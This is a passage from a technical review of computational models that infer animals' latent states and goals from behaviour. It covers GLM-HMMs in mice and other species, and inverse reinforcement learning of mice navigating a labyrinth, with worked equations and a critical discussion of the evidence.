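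The human data came from 27 people who compared two clouds of moving dots. In the first cloud, 70% of the dots moved together, and the participants judged whether the motion in the second was more or less coherent. For 24 of the 27, a model with two or three latent states predicted choices better than the lapse model. The two-state model's advantage was small, about 0.9% per choice, but it compounds to a factor of 90 over a session of 500 trials.

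The human participants used the stimulus in both states, but leaned toward "more" in one and "less" in the other. They switched a median of six times per session, so they stayed in a state for roughly 70 trials at a time. Human biases can therefore persist much as mouse biases do, but these people had no state like the ones in which mice got 40% of trials wrong. Ashwood and colleagues point out that the difference could be due to the species or the task.

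*Dynamic predictive templates in perception* uses a two-state model with only two inputs, the contrast of the stimulus and the participant's previous response. It calls a state "external" if contrast has the larger weight and "internal" if the previous response does. These labels depend on how contrast is scaled. Doubling the contrast values would halve the weight on contrast without changing any prediction, but could change a state's label from "external" to "internal".

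Rats' latent states look similar under two different models of choice. *Diurnal rhythms of choice* (2026) compares the GLM-HMM with a model in which each state has its own drift-diffusion process, where noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a bound. In every rat, the states from the two models overlapped more than chance would produce, and the models predicted choices about equally well. Some overlap is expected when two models are fitted to the same animal, but the result suggests that the states don't depend entirely on the GLM-HMM's logistic rule. In the two rats examined in detail, the three states differed mainly in the stimulus weight, whereas the mice had biased states.

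### Response times and missed trials

Ashwood and colleagues inferred the states from choices alone, so other measurements, such as response time, can test whether the states correspond to anything about the mouse besides its choices. Response time was measured from the appearance of the patch until the reward or the noise. Its distribution differed between the engaged and biased states in all 37 wheel mice, and the slowest responses came from the biased states.

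That evidence is weaker than it sounds. Humans and monkeys make more errors on slow trials, and mice may do the same. Since the model tends to assign errors to the biased states, it could assign slow trials to them even if the mouse's underlying condition had no effect on its speed.

Missed trials largely avoid this problem, because they add no evidence about the state. In the flashing-light task, missed trials were 3.2% more common in the other three states than in the engaged state. The difference is in the expected direction but small, given that the mice missed 21% of trials overall.

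### Arousal and movement

Hulsey and colleagues designed their experiment to produce a wide range of arousal. Their 13 mice stood on a running wheel and waited several seconds between trials, so they could run hard or become drowsy. Eight classified sounds and five classified tilted stripes by licking a left or right port.

Because the model treated "no response" as a third choice, it could distinguish mice that favored one side from mice that had stopped taking part. All 13 mice had a disengaged state, in which they rarely responded, and an "optimal" state, in which their choices were accurate and unbiased. They also had at least one state in between, in which they either favored one side or answered correctly on one side but withheld responses on the other. One mouse licked mostly left for 30 trials, stopped responding for 14, licked mostly left for another 29, and then chose accurately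 for about 20 minutes.

Hulsey and colleagues measured each mouse's pupil size, which increases with arousal, and its facial movements and running speed just before each stimulus. They did not include these measurements in the GLM-HMM. The mice were most likely to be in the optimal state when their pupils were of intermediate size, and most likely to be disengaged when their pupils were very small or very large. This relationship also held on trials when the mice stood still.

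A curve based on pupil size accounted for 72% of the variation in the probability of the optimal state. Facial movement and running speed accounted for 49% and 44%, and the shapes of their relationships to that probability varied more between mice. Pupil size and running speed also fluctuated less from trial to trial in the optimal state. A classifier using all the measurements and their recent variability distinguished the optimal state from the disengaged one with 88% accuracy, and from the states in between with 78% accuracy.

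To test whether these accuracies could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the state labels and retrained the classifier. However, shuffling breaks up the long runs of trials in the same state. Pupil size and latent state both change slowly, so in a single mouse they could line up by chance more often than the shuffled data suggest. But chance is very unlikely to produce the same hump-shaped curve in nearly all 13 mice.

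The correlation doesn't establish the direction of causation. High arousal might disrupt a mouse's performance, or a mouse that has given up on the task might start running, and distinguishing these possibilities requires an intervention.

### Silencing brain pathways

In *Opponent control of behavior by dorsomedial striatal pathways depends on task demands and internal state*, Bolkan and Stone (2022) had mice run through a virtual T-shaped maze with brief cues on both sides of the stem. The mice earned a reward by turning toward the side with more cues. On a random 10 to 20% of trials, a laser silenced, in one half of the brain, one of two output pathways of the striatum, a deep region involved in selecting actions.

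Silencing the indirect pathway made the mice favor the opposite side, and their accuracy was 42 percentage points higher when that side was correct. Silencing the direct pathway made them favor the same side by 37 points. In mice without the light-sensitive protein, the laser produced a difference of only 6 points.

Bolkan and Stone then fitted a GLM-HMM with three latent states to the choices of 13 mice for each pathway, using the laser as one of the inputs. In two states, the mice relied heavily on the cues, and the laser had a large effect in only one of them. In the third state, the mice mostly repeated earlier choices and the laser had little effect. The three-state model predicted 1.6% more choices correctly than a single logistic rule did, and 3.5% more on trials with the laser.

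The laser came on at random, so its timing can't have depended on the mouse's condition. However, the laser was one of the model's inputs, so the model could separate states by how much the laser affected the mouse's choices, and the two cue-following states differ mainly in that effect. The contrast with the choice-repeating state is stronger evidence, because the mice also behaved differently in that state on trials without the laser.

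A comparison between mazes, which needs no latent states, supports the same conclusion. Silencing the pathways had much weaker effects in two easier versions of the maze, one with all the cues on the rewarded side and one with cues that stayed visible from the start, although the mice were more accurate in these versions. So the pathways seem to matter most when a mouse has to add up evidence and remember it, and good performance alone doesn't mean that the mouse is relying on them.

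Researchers have since used the model to filter their data. *Striatal pathways oppositely shift cortical activity along the decision axis* (2025) fits a GLM-HMM to data from mice in the same kind of task to pick out sustained stretches of high performance. This is practical, but conclusions from these stretches apply only to mice that are performing well.

### Switching states in flies and monkeys

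Male fruit flies adjust their courtship song to what the female does. Calhoun, Pillow and Murthy (2019), in *Unsupervised identification of the internal states that shape natural behavior*, found that males switch between several latent states, each of which links the same feedback to song differently. One state's feedback weights predicted song less well in another state, which suggests that the states differed in how males used feedback and not only in how much they sang.

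The researchers also made male flies switch states by activating a pair of neurons called pIP10, which biologists had regarded as command neurons that simply produce song. Besides producing song, the activation changed how the male used feedback to choose his song. This doesn't establish that these neurons cause the switches in ordinary courtship, but it is more direct evidence than any correlation with pupil size.

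Murthy expected other researchers to use the approach widely to connect neural activity with natural behavior, according to Princeton University's *Neuroscientists develop models to identify internal states of the brain* (2019). They have done so in animals as different as flies and monkeys. In *Dorsal raphe nucleus controls motivation-state transitions in monkeys* (2025), monkeys saw dots whose color and number indicated the value of an opportunity, which they could then pursue or reject. A model with two states of motivation reproduced the monkeys' long runs of repeated decisions, which a single logistic rule could not. The study concludes that the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small brainstem area that supplies much of the brain's serotonin, controls the transitions between these states.

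### Latent states that contain learning rules

A logistic rule with fixed weights poorly describes an animal whose choices depend on what it has learned over many trials. The previous choice and the last reward capture only a little of that history. Some researchers have therefore replaced the stimulus weights in each latent state with learning rules.

One such model, the mixture-of-agents hidden Markov model, describes rats in a two-step task. A rat first chooses between two ports. Each choice leads to one outcome port 80% of the time and to the other 20% of the time. One outcome port delivers water 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time, and these probabilities swap without warning. Sometimes a rat's choice leads to the less likely outcome port and the rat gets water there. A rat that repeats rewarded choices should then make the same first choice again, while one that considers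 where its choices lead should switch, because the other choice usually leads to that port.

The model gives each latent state its own weights on several such learning rules. The 20 rats typically began a session in a state where they sought out outcome ports they hadn't visited recently. They then moved to a state where they relied more on planning to reach the better port, and ended in one where reward influenced them less and they repeated themselves more. The researchers identified the middle state partly by its large weight on planning, so that weight is not an independent finding.

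The rats' speed is better evidence. They started new trials sooner in the planning state than in the final one, even after the researchers allowed for gradual changes over the session. Still, the latent state explained only about 2% of the variation in speed, compared with 12% for time. In recordings from another four rats, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, responded to the expected value of an outcome most strongly in the planning state.

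Le, Yildirim and colleagues studied a simpler task in *Mixtures of strategies underlie rodent behavior during reversal learning* (2023). On each trial, a mouse turned a wheel left or right. One direction always earned a reward and the other never did, and the two swapped without warning, usually after 15 to 25 trials. The best strategy is to repeat a rewarded turn and switch after an unrewarded one, which makes 93 to 96% of choices correct. After 30 days of training, the 21 mice averaged 62% correct.

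In 20 of the 21 mice, performance also varied more from one block of trials to the next than a single strategy would predict. Le and colleagues modeled this variation with a hidden Markov model that has one latent state per block instead of one per trial. Each state has a curve describing how the mouse switches sides after a swap. The curve's three parameters are how long the mouse takes to switch, how abruptly it switches, and how often it still makes errors afterward.

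The number of states that best predicted held-out blocks ranged from two to six across mice. Seventeen mice used states with low, intermediate and high performance, while the other four used only low and high ones. This kind of model can't detect when a mouse loses interest halfway through a block, because it allows state changes only between blocks.

Le and colleagues then asked which learning rules could produce these curves. In Q-learning, the mouse keeps a value for each direction and updates the one it has just chosen:

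new value = old value + γ × (reward − old value)

The reward is 1 or 0, and γ is the learning rate. Suppose the value of left is 1 and the value of right is 0.3 when the rewarded side changes from left to right. The value of left falls below 0.3 after six unrewarded left turns if the learning rate is 0.2, and after one if it is 0.8.

A mouse could instead infer which side is currently better. Suppose it is 95% sure that left is better, and believes that the better side delivers a reward on 95% of trials and the other on 5%. One unrewarded left turn lowers its confidence in left to 50%, and a second lowers it to about 5%. Such a mouse switches quickly and then makes few errors, because it treats evidence against one side as evidence for the other.

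Le and colleagues simulated both kinds of learner with many parameter values and sorted the resulting curves into six types. A classifier identified the type of a new simulated learner 88% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. When they applied it to the real mice, the share of blocks that resembled inference rose from 9% in the first five days to 22% on day 30, and the rest resembled Q-learning. But the classifier must choose one of the six types, so it would assign one even to a mouse that used neither rule.

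### When a bias pays

In the first 90 trials of the wheel task, a mouse earns less water if it favors one side. In the later blocks, the patch appears on one side on 80% of trials, so a mouse that always turns toward that side is rewarded 80% of the time without looking at the screen. That is not much worse than the example mouse's 90% accuracy when engaged.

Mohammadi and colleagues analyzed whole sessions from 37 mice with their model of input-driven transitions, and focused on four latent states. In the two engaged states, the mice relied strongly on the stimulus, with a mild bias to the left in one state and to the right in the other. In the two biased states, they relied less on the stimulus and had a stronger bias.

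During the biased blocks, the mice spent about 72% of their time in states biased toward the side where the patch was more common. They took a median of nine trials to enter such a state after a block began. This is quick given that nothing signaled the change, and it suggests that many of the biases in these blocks were useful responses to the task. The median dwell time in each of the four states was between 10 and 15 trials.

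These medians don't show the large differences between sessions of the same mouse. One mouse, whose sessions averaged 821 trials, changed state fewer than 10 times in about 18% of them and more than 40 times in about 63%.

A mouse's recent choices and the recent positions of the patch predicted switches between left-leaning and right-leaning states. Recent rewards predicted moves from the engaged states to the biased ones. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that mice become less interested in the task once they have drunk enough. In support of this, biased states became more common toward the end of sessions, when the mice had collected more water.

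But the reward input is a poor measure of thirst. It is a running average with a time constant of four trials, the value that best predicted held-out choices among those the researchers tried. It therefore mainly reflects rewards from the last few trials, whereas thirst should change over hundreds of trials. The mouse could instead infer from a run of rewards that it has found the more common side and can stop looking so carefully. Mohammadi and colleagues also allow that disengagement may sometimes be an adaptive change of strategy.

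Their mice tended to begin sessions in the biased states and become engaged later, whereas Ashwood and colleagues had found that most of the wheel mice were probably engaged from the start. Both analyses used data from the International Brain Laboratory, but they included different trials and different numbers of states. The same trial can therefore count as engaged in one analysis and biased in the other, so comparing percentages of "engaged" trials across studies is risky.

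### What "engaged" and "biased" mean

The GLM-HMM estimates the weights for each state, but researchers choose the states' names. "Engaged" is a fair name for a state in which the mouse uses the stimulus and gets 90% of trials right, and "biased" simply describes the choices. Several of the studies call the biased states "disengaged", which adds a claim about the cause of those choices.

The slow responses and missed trials give that claim some support. But mice in the flashing-light task were still right on 77% of trials in their right-biased state, which would be impossible if they had ignored the light. Hulsey and colleagues provide the best evidence that biased and disengaged states are different. When not responding counted as a choice, the biased and disengaged states appeared separately, and the arousal measures distinguished the optimal state from the disengaged state better than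 from the biased and other intermediate states.

Pupil size shows a similar pattern. On average, it differed from the mouse's best size by 7% in the optimal state, 9% in the intermediate states and 12.6% in the disengaged state. The figure for the optimal state is low partly because Hulsey and colleagues defined the best size as the one at which that state was most likely. This definition doesn't affect the difference between the other two figures in the same way, and that difference places the biased mice closer to the optimal state than to the disengaged one.

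A biased mouse might also be exploring, as Pisupati and colleagues argue for lapses in general. Their rats lapsed less when flashes and clicks came together, which fits the idea that animals have less reason to explore when the evidence is better. But persistent biased states could produce the same result if the stimulus weight in them is above zero, because stronger evidence would then overcome the bias more often.

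Long runs in one direction are also an inefficient way to explore a task with fixed rules. A mouse that turns left for a dozen trials regardless of the patch has little left to learn by the last few. Exploration makes more sense in the two-step and reversal tasks, where the better option changes. In the two-step task, the exploratory state occurred mainly at the start of the session, when the rat couldn't yet know which port was better.

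The wheel mice knew which way to turn, because they chose correctly for long stretches. Ashwood and colleagues also analyzed only sessions after the mice had learned the task and their performance had stabilized. But their learning may still have been incomplete in that they hadn't learned that favoring one side earns them less water, since a biased turn is rewarded about half the time even when they ignore the patch. The reversal task fits this reading, because the mice there used more inference as training went on but still relied mostly on slower methods after 30 days.

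The human participants had a separate session to learn the task and still switched between opposite biases, so switching between biased states doesn't require ignorance of the rules. For the mice, lengthening the wait after each error would help to separate the explanations. A mouse that favors one side because the penalty for errors is small should do so less when the wait is longer, whereas a mouse that is drowsy or no longer thirsty should change much less.

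## Inferring goals that change gradually: dynamic inverse reinforcement learning

In the wheel task, researchers can assume that a mouse wants sugar water and study only how it chooses. A freely roaming mouse may want several things in one evening, and researchers must infer them mainly from its path. Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning models such a mouse with a few separate reward functions, called goal components, whose importance rises and falls over time.

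### A night in the labyrinth

The method's main test uses a data set that many later studies also use. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave each mouse a cage with a tunnel to a dark maze and left it alone for seven hours. Each path into the maze forks six times, which makes 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, or 127 locations in total.

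Ten of the mice were thirsty, and their only source of water was a port at one of the dead ends. After each drop, the port gave nothing for 90 seconds. Another ten mice had food and water in the cage and got nothing from the port. One of these hardly entered the maze, so Rosenberg and colleagues excluded it.

All ten thirsty mice found the port within 2,000 seconds, and after about ten drinks they could find their way back efficiently. Late in the night, about three quarters of their trips from the entrance to the port had no wrong turns, and the fastest took two seconds. Even so, the thirsty mice spent 84% of their time in the maze exploring, compared with 95% for the other mice. Rosenberg and colleagues define exploring as any time when a mouse is not on a direct path to the water or the exit.

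### Why one reward function fits badly

Classic inverse reinforcement learning would look for a single reward function for the whole night, and would have trouble explaining even a direct trip to the port and back. In these models, a mouse collects a location's reward for every second it spends there, so a port rewarding enough to explain why the mouse went there should also make it stay. The real mice generally left after drinking, although nothing forced them to.

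With a fixed reward function, the policy also depends only on where the mouse is. On a direct trip, the mouse passes each of the six junctions on the route twice, once on the way to water and once on the way home. The best fixed policy therefore gives each direction a probability of 50%. A simulated mouse with this policy would go straight to the port on only one trip in 64.

One remedy is to describe the mouse's situation more fully. The 90-second rule makes the reward depend on what the mouse did earlier, as *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) points out. A model that tracked the time since the last drink could therefore explain why the mouse leaves even if it values water as much as before.

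Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning instead lets the reward function change over time. Many reward functions can explain the same behavior even when the reward is fixed. Letting the reward vary makes this ambiguity worse because it can arise at every time step, according to *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025). To reduce the ambiguity, the paper proposes either assuming that rewards change as rarely as possible or building all of them from a shared set of features.

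### Goal maps and their weights

The labyrinth model of Ashwood and colleagues builds every reward function from the same few goal components, which they call goal maps. With K maps, the reward for location s at time t is a weighted sum:

r_t(s) = α_1,t × u_1(s) + … + α_K,t × u_K(s)

Here u_k(s) is the number that map k assigns to location s, and α_k,t is the weight of that map at time t. Only the weights change over time. For example, a water map might be 1 at the port and a home map 1 at the entrance, with both 0 everywhere else. With weights of 5 and 1, water is worth five times as much as home. If the weights later change to 1 and 4, home is worth four times as much as water.

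The shared maps reduce the number of parameters. A separate reward for each of 127 locations at each of 20 time steps would require 127 × 20 = 2,540 parameters. A model with two maps has 294, of which 127 × 2 = 254 are for the maps and 20 × 2 = 40 are for the weights. The fit to the thirsty mice used about 3,200 decisions, so a model with separate rewards would have had almost one parameter per decision.

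The model also assumes that the weights drift slowly, because thirst and tiredness change slowly compared with the time between two turns. It expresses this as a random walk:

α_k,t = α_k,t−1 + noise

The noise comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Ashwood and colleagues chose a σ of 0.25 for the thirsty mice, so a weight typically moves by about 1 over 16 seconds. The prior makes a change of 2 in a single second about a trillion times less probable than the same change spread evenly over eight seconds. The method can still infer a sudden change, but only if the mouse's choices provide strong evidence for it.

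Larger maps can weaken this smoothing, however. Doubling every number in a map and halving its weights leaves the rewards unchanged, so with larger maps, a smaller jump in the weights can produce the same jump in reward. A penalty on large maps limits this. For both groups of mice, the chosen penalty was the smallest nonzero value tried.

This may be one reason σ seems to matter little in practice. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) varied σ from 0.01 to 10 for a simulated agent that changed goals abruptly, and found that it had only a minor influence on the inferred rewards.

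### From rewards to choices

To compare a reward function with a mouse's path, the model has to turn rewards into probabilities of actions. It first calculates the value of each action a at each location s:

Q_t(s, a) = r_t(s) + γ × [sum over s′ of P(s′, given s and a) × V_t(s′)]

V_t(s′) = log [sum over a′ of e^(Q_t(s′, a′))]

The value of an action is the reward at the current location plus the value of the next location multiplied by the discount factor γ. The second line defines the value of a location as a "soft" maximum of the values of the actions available there. If two actions are worth 3 and 1, the location is worth 3.13, slightly more than the better action alone. If both are worth 3, the location is worth 3.69. The extra value comes from assuming that the animal seeks reward but also keeps its choices as random as it can.

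Each equation depends on the other, so a computer starts with a guess and applies them repeatedly until the values settle. The probability of each action then follows from the Boltzmann policy:

P(action a, given location s at time t) = e^(Q_t(s, a)) / [sum over a′ of e^(Q_t(s, a′))]

With only two actions, this is the logistic rule applied to the difference between their values.

The mouse at the junction has its nest one step to the left and water three steps to the right. With a discount factor of 0.9 and weights of 5 for water and 1 for the nest, turning right is worth 0.9³ × 5 = 3.65 and turning left is worth 0.9, so the mouse turns right with probability 0.94. If the weights change to 1 for water and 4 for the nest, turning right is worth 0.73 and turning left is worth 3.6, and the probability of turning right drops to 0.05.

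The size of the weights also determines how consistently the mouse chooses. Halving the first pair, to 2.5 and 0.5, leaves water five times as valuable as the nest but lowers the probability of turning right from 0.94 to 0.80. A fall in all the weights could therefore mean that the mouse cares less about everything or that it chooses more carelessly, and the two are indistinguishable in the model.

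Another assumption in the equations is that, at every time step, the mouse plans as if its present reward function will last forever. On the way to the port, it doesn't consider that it will soon want to go home. Ashwood and colleagues considered a version in which the mouse foresees all its later rewards, but kept the simpler one because it is faster to compute and because it is unclear which is more realistic for a mouse.

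### Fitting the maps and the weights

Neither the maps nor the weights are known in advance. The fitting procedure starts from random values for both and alternates between them:

1. Calculate the rewards at every time step, then the policy.
2. Hold the weights fixed, and adjust the maps to make the recorded actions more probable, minus the penalty on large maps.
3. Recalculate the rewards and the policy with the new maps.
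4. Hold the maps fixed, and adjust the weights to make the actions more probable, minus the penalty from the random walk.

The procedure repeats these steps until the values stop changing. Like expectation-maximization, it alternates between steps and can get stuck at a local optimum, but it has no latent states to infer. The researchers therefore ran it from several random starting points. They chose σ, the discount factor and the penalty on the maps by how well the model predicted runs left out of the fit. The number of maps is a separate question, because models with two and three maps sometimes predicted about equally well. A fit to about 4,000 decisions took 20 minutes on a laptop.

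Here t counts the seconds since the mouse entered the maze on its current run, and all runs by all mice in a group share one set of weights. At second five, a mouse on its thirtieth run of the night has the same weights as another mouse on its ninetieth. The model therefore describes the course of a typical run. It can't show a mouse becoming less thirsty over the seven hours, which is the kind of slow change that the random walk was meant to represent.

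### Recovering two known goals

Ashwood and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated agent in a 5 × 5 grid. One map rewarded a home square in the upper left corner, and the other a water square at the bottom center. Water was the most rewarding square for about the first 25 of 50 time steps, and home was the most rewarding at the end. The researchers fitted the model to 80% of the agent's 200 runs.

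The recovered maps and weights closely matched the true ones after the researchers put the maps in the right order and adjusted their signs and scales. They also allowed for a constant, because adding the same number to every location's reward changes no choices. A similar simulation in the 127-location maze also succeeded.

These tests show that the fitting procedure works when the agent behaves as the model assumes. In the grid test, the procedure also used the true discount factor and σ, which are unknown for a mouse.

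### Selecting the runs

The shared weights make sense only if the runs follow a similar course. A mouse that heads for the port and one that wanders for ten minutes can't have the same goals at every second. Ashwood and colleagues therefore wrote each run as a string of visited locations, one per second, and counted how many insertions, deletions and substitutions it took to turn one string into another. They then clustered similar runs and analyzed the largest cluster for each group of mice.

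This left 200 runs by the thirsty mice and 207 by the others. Each mouse had made over a hundred runs, so these were at most about a fifth of the data. The selection also dropped roughly the first 25 runs of each mouse, which the researchers welcomed because they were not studying learning. To make all runs in a cluster equally long, they shortened the longest quarter and padded the shorter ones as if the mouse had stayed at home. They report that the runs needed little padding, since clustering had already favored runs of similar length.

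The selected runs were far from typical for thirsty mice. In 199 of the 200, the mouse reached the port within eight steps. Rosenberg and colleagues report that, over the whole night, thirsty mice began only about half their runs with a trip to the port and kept exploring after about 90% of drinks.

### Water, home and exploration

For the thirsty mice, the model found two maps, one with a high reward at the water port and another with a high reward at home. The weight of the water map started high and fell, while the weight of the home map rose. After about six seconds, home became more rewarding than water. All other locations had low rewards throughout.

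For the mice that weren't thirsty, the method again found a home map, but the second map instead had rewards spread over much of the maze, a very low reward at home, and a very high one at a location near home. This second map's weight was positive at the start of the run, so Ashwood and colleagues call it the "explore" map. The home map's weight again rose over time.

The port's location provides a check on the method. For the mice that never got water from the port, the inferred reward there was almost the same as the average for the rest of the maze. The method therefore inferred a preference for the port only in the mice that had a reason to go there.

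The rising weight of the home map is less informative. Rosenberg and colleagues define a run as lasting from a mouse's entry into the maze to its exit, so every complete run ends at home, and the padding adds more time there. A model with time-varying rewards would almost certainly assign home a higher reward toward the end.

Ashwood and colleagues attribute the falling weight of the water map to satiation and fatigue, but both seem unlikely after a few seconds and a single drop of water. The weight falls at about the time a mouse would reach the port, six steps into the maze. The port is then empty for 90 seconds, so even a mouse that is still thirsty has good reason to leave. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) criticizes earlier models with time-varying rewards for ignoring this kind of effect, where an animal's history influences its decisions.

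The "explore" map is the most interesting result because nothing in the model specified it in advance. But mice may explore without a goal. Rosenberg and colleagues found that mice prefer to keep moving forward through junctions and to alternate left and right turns. A simulated mouse with just four such turning probabilities, the same at every junction, covered the maze 87% as efficiently as real mice did. It also reproduced about half of the variation in how often the mice without water rewards visited different dead ends.

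The goal-map model can't represent a habit of alternating turns, because it predicts choices from the location and the time but not from the previous turn. It could instead assign rewards to the places where such habits lead. The map would then be a fair summary of where the mice went, but not evidence that they valued those places.

### Comparison with fixed rewards

Ashwood and colleagues compared their model with two established methods that infer a single fixed reward function. One gives each location its own reward, and the other uses a neural network to calculate the reward from the location. In both groups of mice, the model with changing weights predicted held-out runs much better.

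The researchers used each fitted model of the thirsty mice to simulate 200 runs of eight steps. With changing weights, 191 runs reached the port, close to the 199 for real mice, but no runs reached it with either kind of fixed reward.

This is strong evidence that a policy for these runs has to change over time. It is weaker evidence about goals, because the fixed-reward methods had no information about time. A model that recorded how often mice turned each way at each location and second would have the same advantage without attributing any goals to them. The researchers also tuned the model on the same held-out runs they used to measure its performance, which probably made it look slightly better than it is, but this can't account for a gap of 191 runs to none.

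They acknowledge three other limits. The method needs over a hundred runs, because a single decision may reveal nothing about the active goal. A mouse that walks into the maze, for instance, could be looking for water or exploring. The model also learns a separate reward for every location, which would be impractical in a much larger environment. Finally, the inferred rewards depend on assuming that the animal follows a Boltzmann policy.

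### Later work with weights and maps

In *Modeling Complex Animal Behavior with Latent State Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Jha, Geadah and Pillow (2024), from the same group, write that a main limitation of the earlier model was that it pooled runs from different mice. They also report that its rewards changed in discrete switches, even though the model assumed smooth change. Their new model therefore has discrete goals. So does the method of Zhu and colleagues, which predicted the labyrinth runs better than the model with drifting weights did.

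Jha and colleagues fitted their model to each thirsty mouse separately, using all the decisions it made after its first 20 minutes, an average of 15,000 per mouse. The mice sought water only 30 to 40% of the time and spent the rest exploring different parts of the maze. The earlier model had found no "explore" map for these animals, most likely because the clustering had left out most of their exploration.

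Drifting weights also appear in a later model of movement. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes behavior as a changing mixture of "motifs", which are patterns learned from how actions lead from one situation to the next. Several motifs can be active at once, so the model doesn't have to assign a mouse that sniffs while walking to only a sniffing state or only a walking state. For mice moving freely in an open space, the model tracks eight points on the body 30 times a second, and the motif weights follow a random walk like the one for goal maps.

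A neural network given only these weights predicted people's labels for the behavior more accurately than when it was given the output of three other methods. But Wang and colleagues did not infer any rewards from these recordings, and the weights describe how the mouse's movements change and combine rather than what it wants.

Wang and colleagues inferred rewards in the labyrinth without drifting weights. An existing algorithm divided the runs into water-seeking, home-seeking and exploration, and the model then gave each of these its own fixed weights on 127 shared motifs. The inferred rewards were highest near the port for water-seeking and near the cage for home-seeking. For exploration, they were fairly even except for a dip near the port. Most motifs mattered mainly for one of the three goals, so the mice's goals in this maze seem to have had little in common for the shared motifs to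 capture. The agreement with earlier results provides less support than it appears to, because Wang and colleagues took the division into three goals from an earlier method for inferring rewards.

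## Inferring goals that switch: models with several reward functions

Other models assume that an animal pursues one goal at a time and switches abruptly between goals. They assign each step of a path to a single goal, and infer both the reward function for each goal and when the animal switches.

The first such models allowed only one goal per run. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, used expectation-maximization to sort whole runs into groups, each with its own reward function. For example, a driver could have one goal on a trip to the store and another when rushing to work. By 2014, a Bayesian method allowed switches within a run, but Zhu and colleagues consider it too slow for even moderately large problems. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives each run a single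 behavioral mode, and infers how many modes there are.

A mouse that drinks and then goes home illustrates the difference. It lives at one end of a short tunnel, with a water port at the other end and two locations in between. It takes three steps to the port, stays for one step to drink, and takes three steps back. The model has two goal components, water and home. Each assigns a probability of 0.9 to the action that serves its goal and 0.1 to the other, and staying at the port counts as serving the water goal.

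If the whole run must have one goal, water explains four of the seven steps and home explains three. If both goals are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the goal is water is 0.9, and the entire trip home counts as three mistakes in a row.

### Hierarchical inverse Q-learning

Hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), the method of Zhu and colleagues, is similar to a GLM-HMM with goals in place of strategies. A Markov chain determines which goal is active at each step, and the mouse follows the Boltzmann policy for that goal's reward function. Researchers supply the recorded paths and the number of goals, K. In the main version, they also supply the probability of reaching each location after each action. The method estimates the initial probabilities of the goals, the transition matrix and the K reward functions.

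The expectation step uses the same forward and backward passes as the GLM-HMM. Suppose both components in the tunnel have a stay probability of 0.9 and are equally likely at the start. The probability that the mouse has the water goal is then 0.99 on its last step toward the port, 0.90 while it drinks, 0.11 as it leaves and 0.02 one step later. HIQL therefore divides the run at the port. The forward pass alone would give 0.47 as the mouse leaves, because a single step away could be a slip.

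The maximization step updates the transition matrix from expected counts. To update the rewards, HIQL samples steps for each component, keeping each step with the probability that it belongs to that component. It then infers one reward function from each sample.

Inferring rewards is usually the slow part. Most methods guess a reward function, solve the decision process to get a policy, compare the policy with the behavior and adjust the guess, many times over. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020) introduced a shortcut that starts from the policy and works backward. Under a Boltzmann policy, the difference in value between two actions a and b at location s is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

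Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = log [P(a at s) / P(b at s)]

Subtracting the discounted value of what comes after each action leaves the difference in reward:

r(s, a) − r(s, b) = log [P(a at s) / P(b at s)] − γ × (value after a − value after b)

For example, a mouse might turn right at a junction 80% of the time and left 20%. The values of the two turns then differ by log 4, or 1.39. If the best continuation is worth 3 after a right turn and 2 after a left turn, and the discount factor is 0.9, future rewards account for 0.9 of the 1.39. The immediate reward for turning right must therefore be 0.49 higher than for turning left. The solver sets up such equations for all the actions at a location and solves them together. It repeats this for every location until the values settle. On a standard test problem, the shortcut was up to several orders of magnitude faster than the usual methods.

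Wang and colleagues use a similar subtraction to turn their motif weights into rewards. The subtraction requires the value of every location, which is practical to compute only when the locations are discrete, so they infer rewards for mice in the maze but not for mice in an open space.

The shortcut makes the rewards easy to compute but weak as evidence of the animal's goals. Since every action at every location can have its own reward, some reward function will always reproduce the observed choice probabilities, even for a mouse that has no goals. A mouse that turns right 80% of the time out of habit gets the same inferred rewards as one that does so because it likes what is on the right. HIQL therefore predicts choices about as well as a model that counts how often each action occurs at each location in each kind of segment. Accurate predictions support the division into segments, but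 they are not evidence that the mouse was maximizing a reward.

#### Giving up in a grid

Zhu and colleagues first tested HIQL on a simulated agent in a 5 × 5 grid. The agent starts in one corner and heads for the opposite one, but sometimes gives up and goes back. Each time it runs into a barrier, it switches goals with 30% probability. If it is still on its way at the eighth step, it gives up with 50% probability.

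From 1,024 runs, HIQL recovered almost exactly the average probability, at each step, that the agent had given up. This is encouraging because the switches depended on barriers and the number of steps, which the model's fixed transition matrix can't represent. The agent's movements were informative enough to locate the switches anyway, so a good fit to an animal doesn't show that its switches follow a Markov chain.

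#### "Thirsty" and "tired" mice

For the labyrinth, Zhu and colleagues used the runs that Ashwood and colleagues had selected, and fitted two goal components to each group of mice. In the thirsty mice, one component, which Zhu and colleagues call "thirsty", leads straight to the water port, and the other, which they call "tired", leads from the port back to the entrance. The thirsty component is more probable early in a run and the tired one later. Mice switched from thirsty to tired more readily than from tired to thirsty.

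The first name is reasonable, but the second is a guess, because the selected runs are too short for a mouse to get tired or quench its thirst. The mice may have gone home because the port was empty or because their food was in the cage.

The mice that weren't thirsty had an "exploring" component and a "tired" one. At each step, a mouse in the exploring component was more likely to switch to the tired one than to stay, so by the formula for dwell time, a visit lasted fewer than two steps on average. This is hard to reconcile with Rosenberg and colleagues, who classified 95% of these mice's time in the maze as exploration. Selecting short, similar runs may explain part of the discrepancy, but visits this brief are poor evidence of a lasting wish to explore.

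The reported accuracy of HIQL's predictions is probably also a little too high. Zhu and colleagues fitted each model from ten starting points and kept the fit that best predicted the held-out runs, so those runs were no longer a fully independent test.

#### Three ways to look for water

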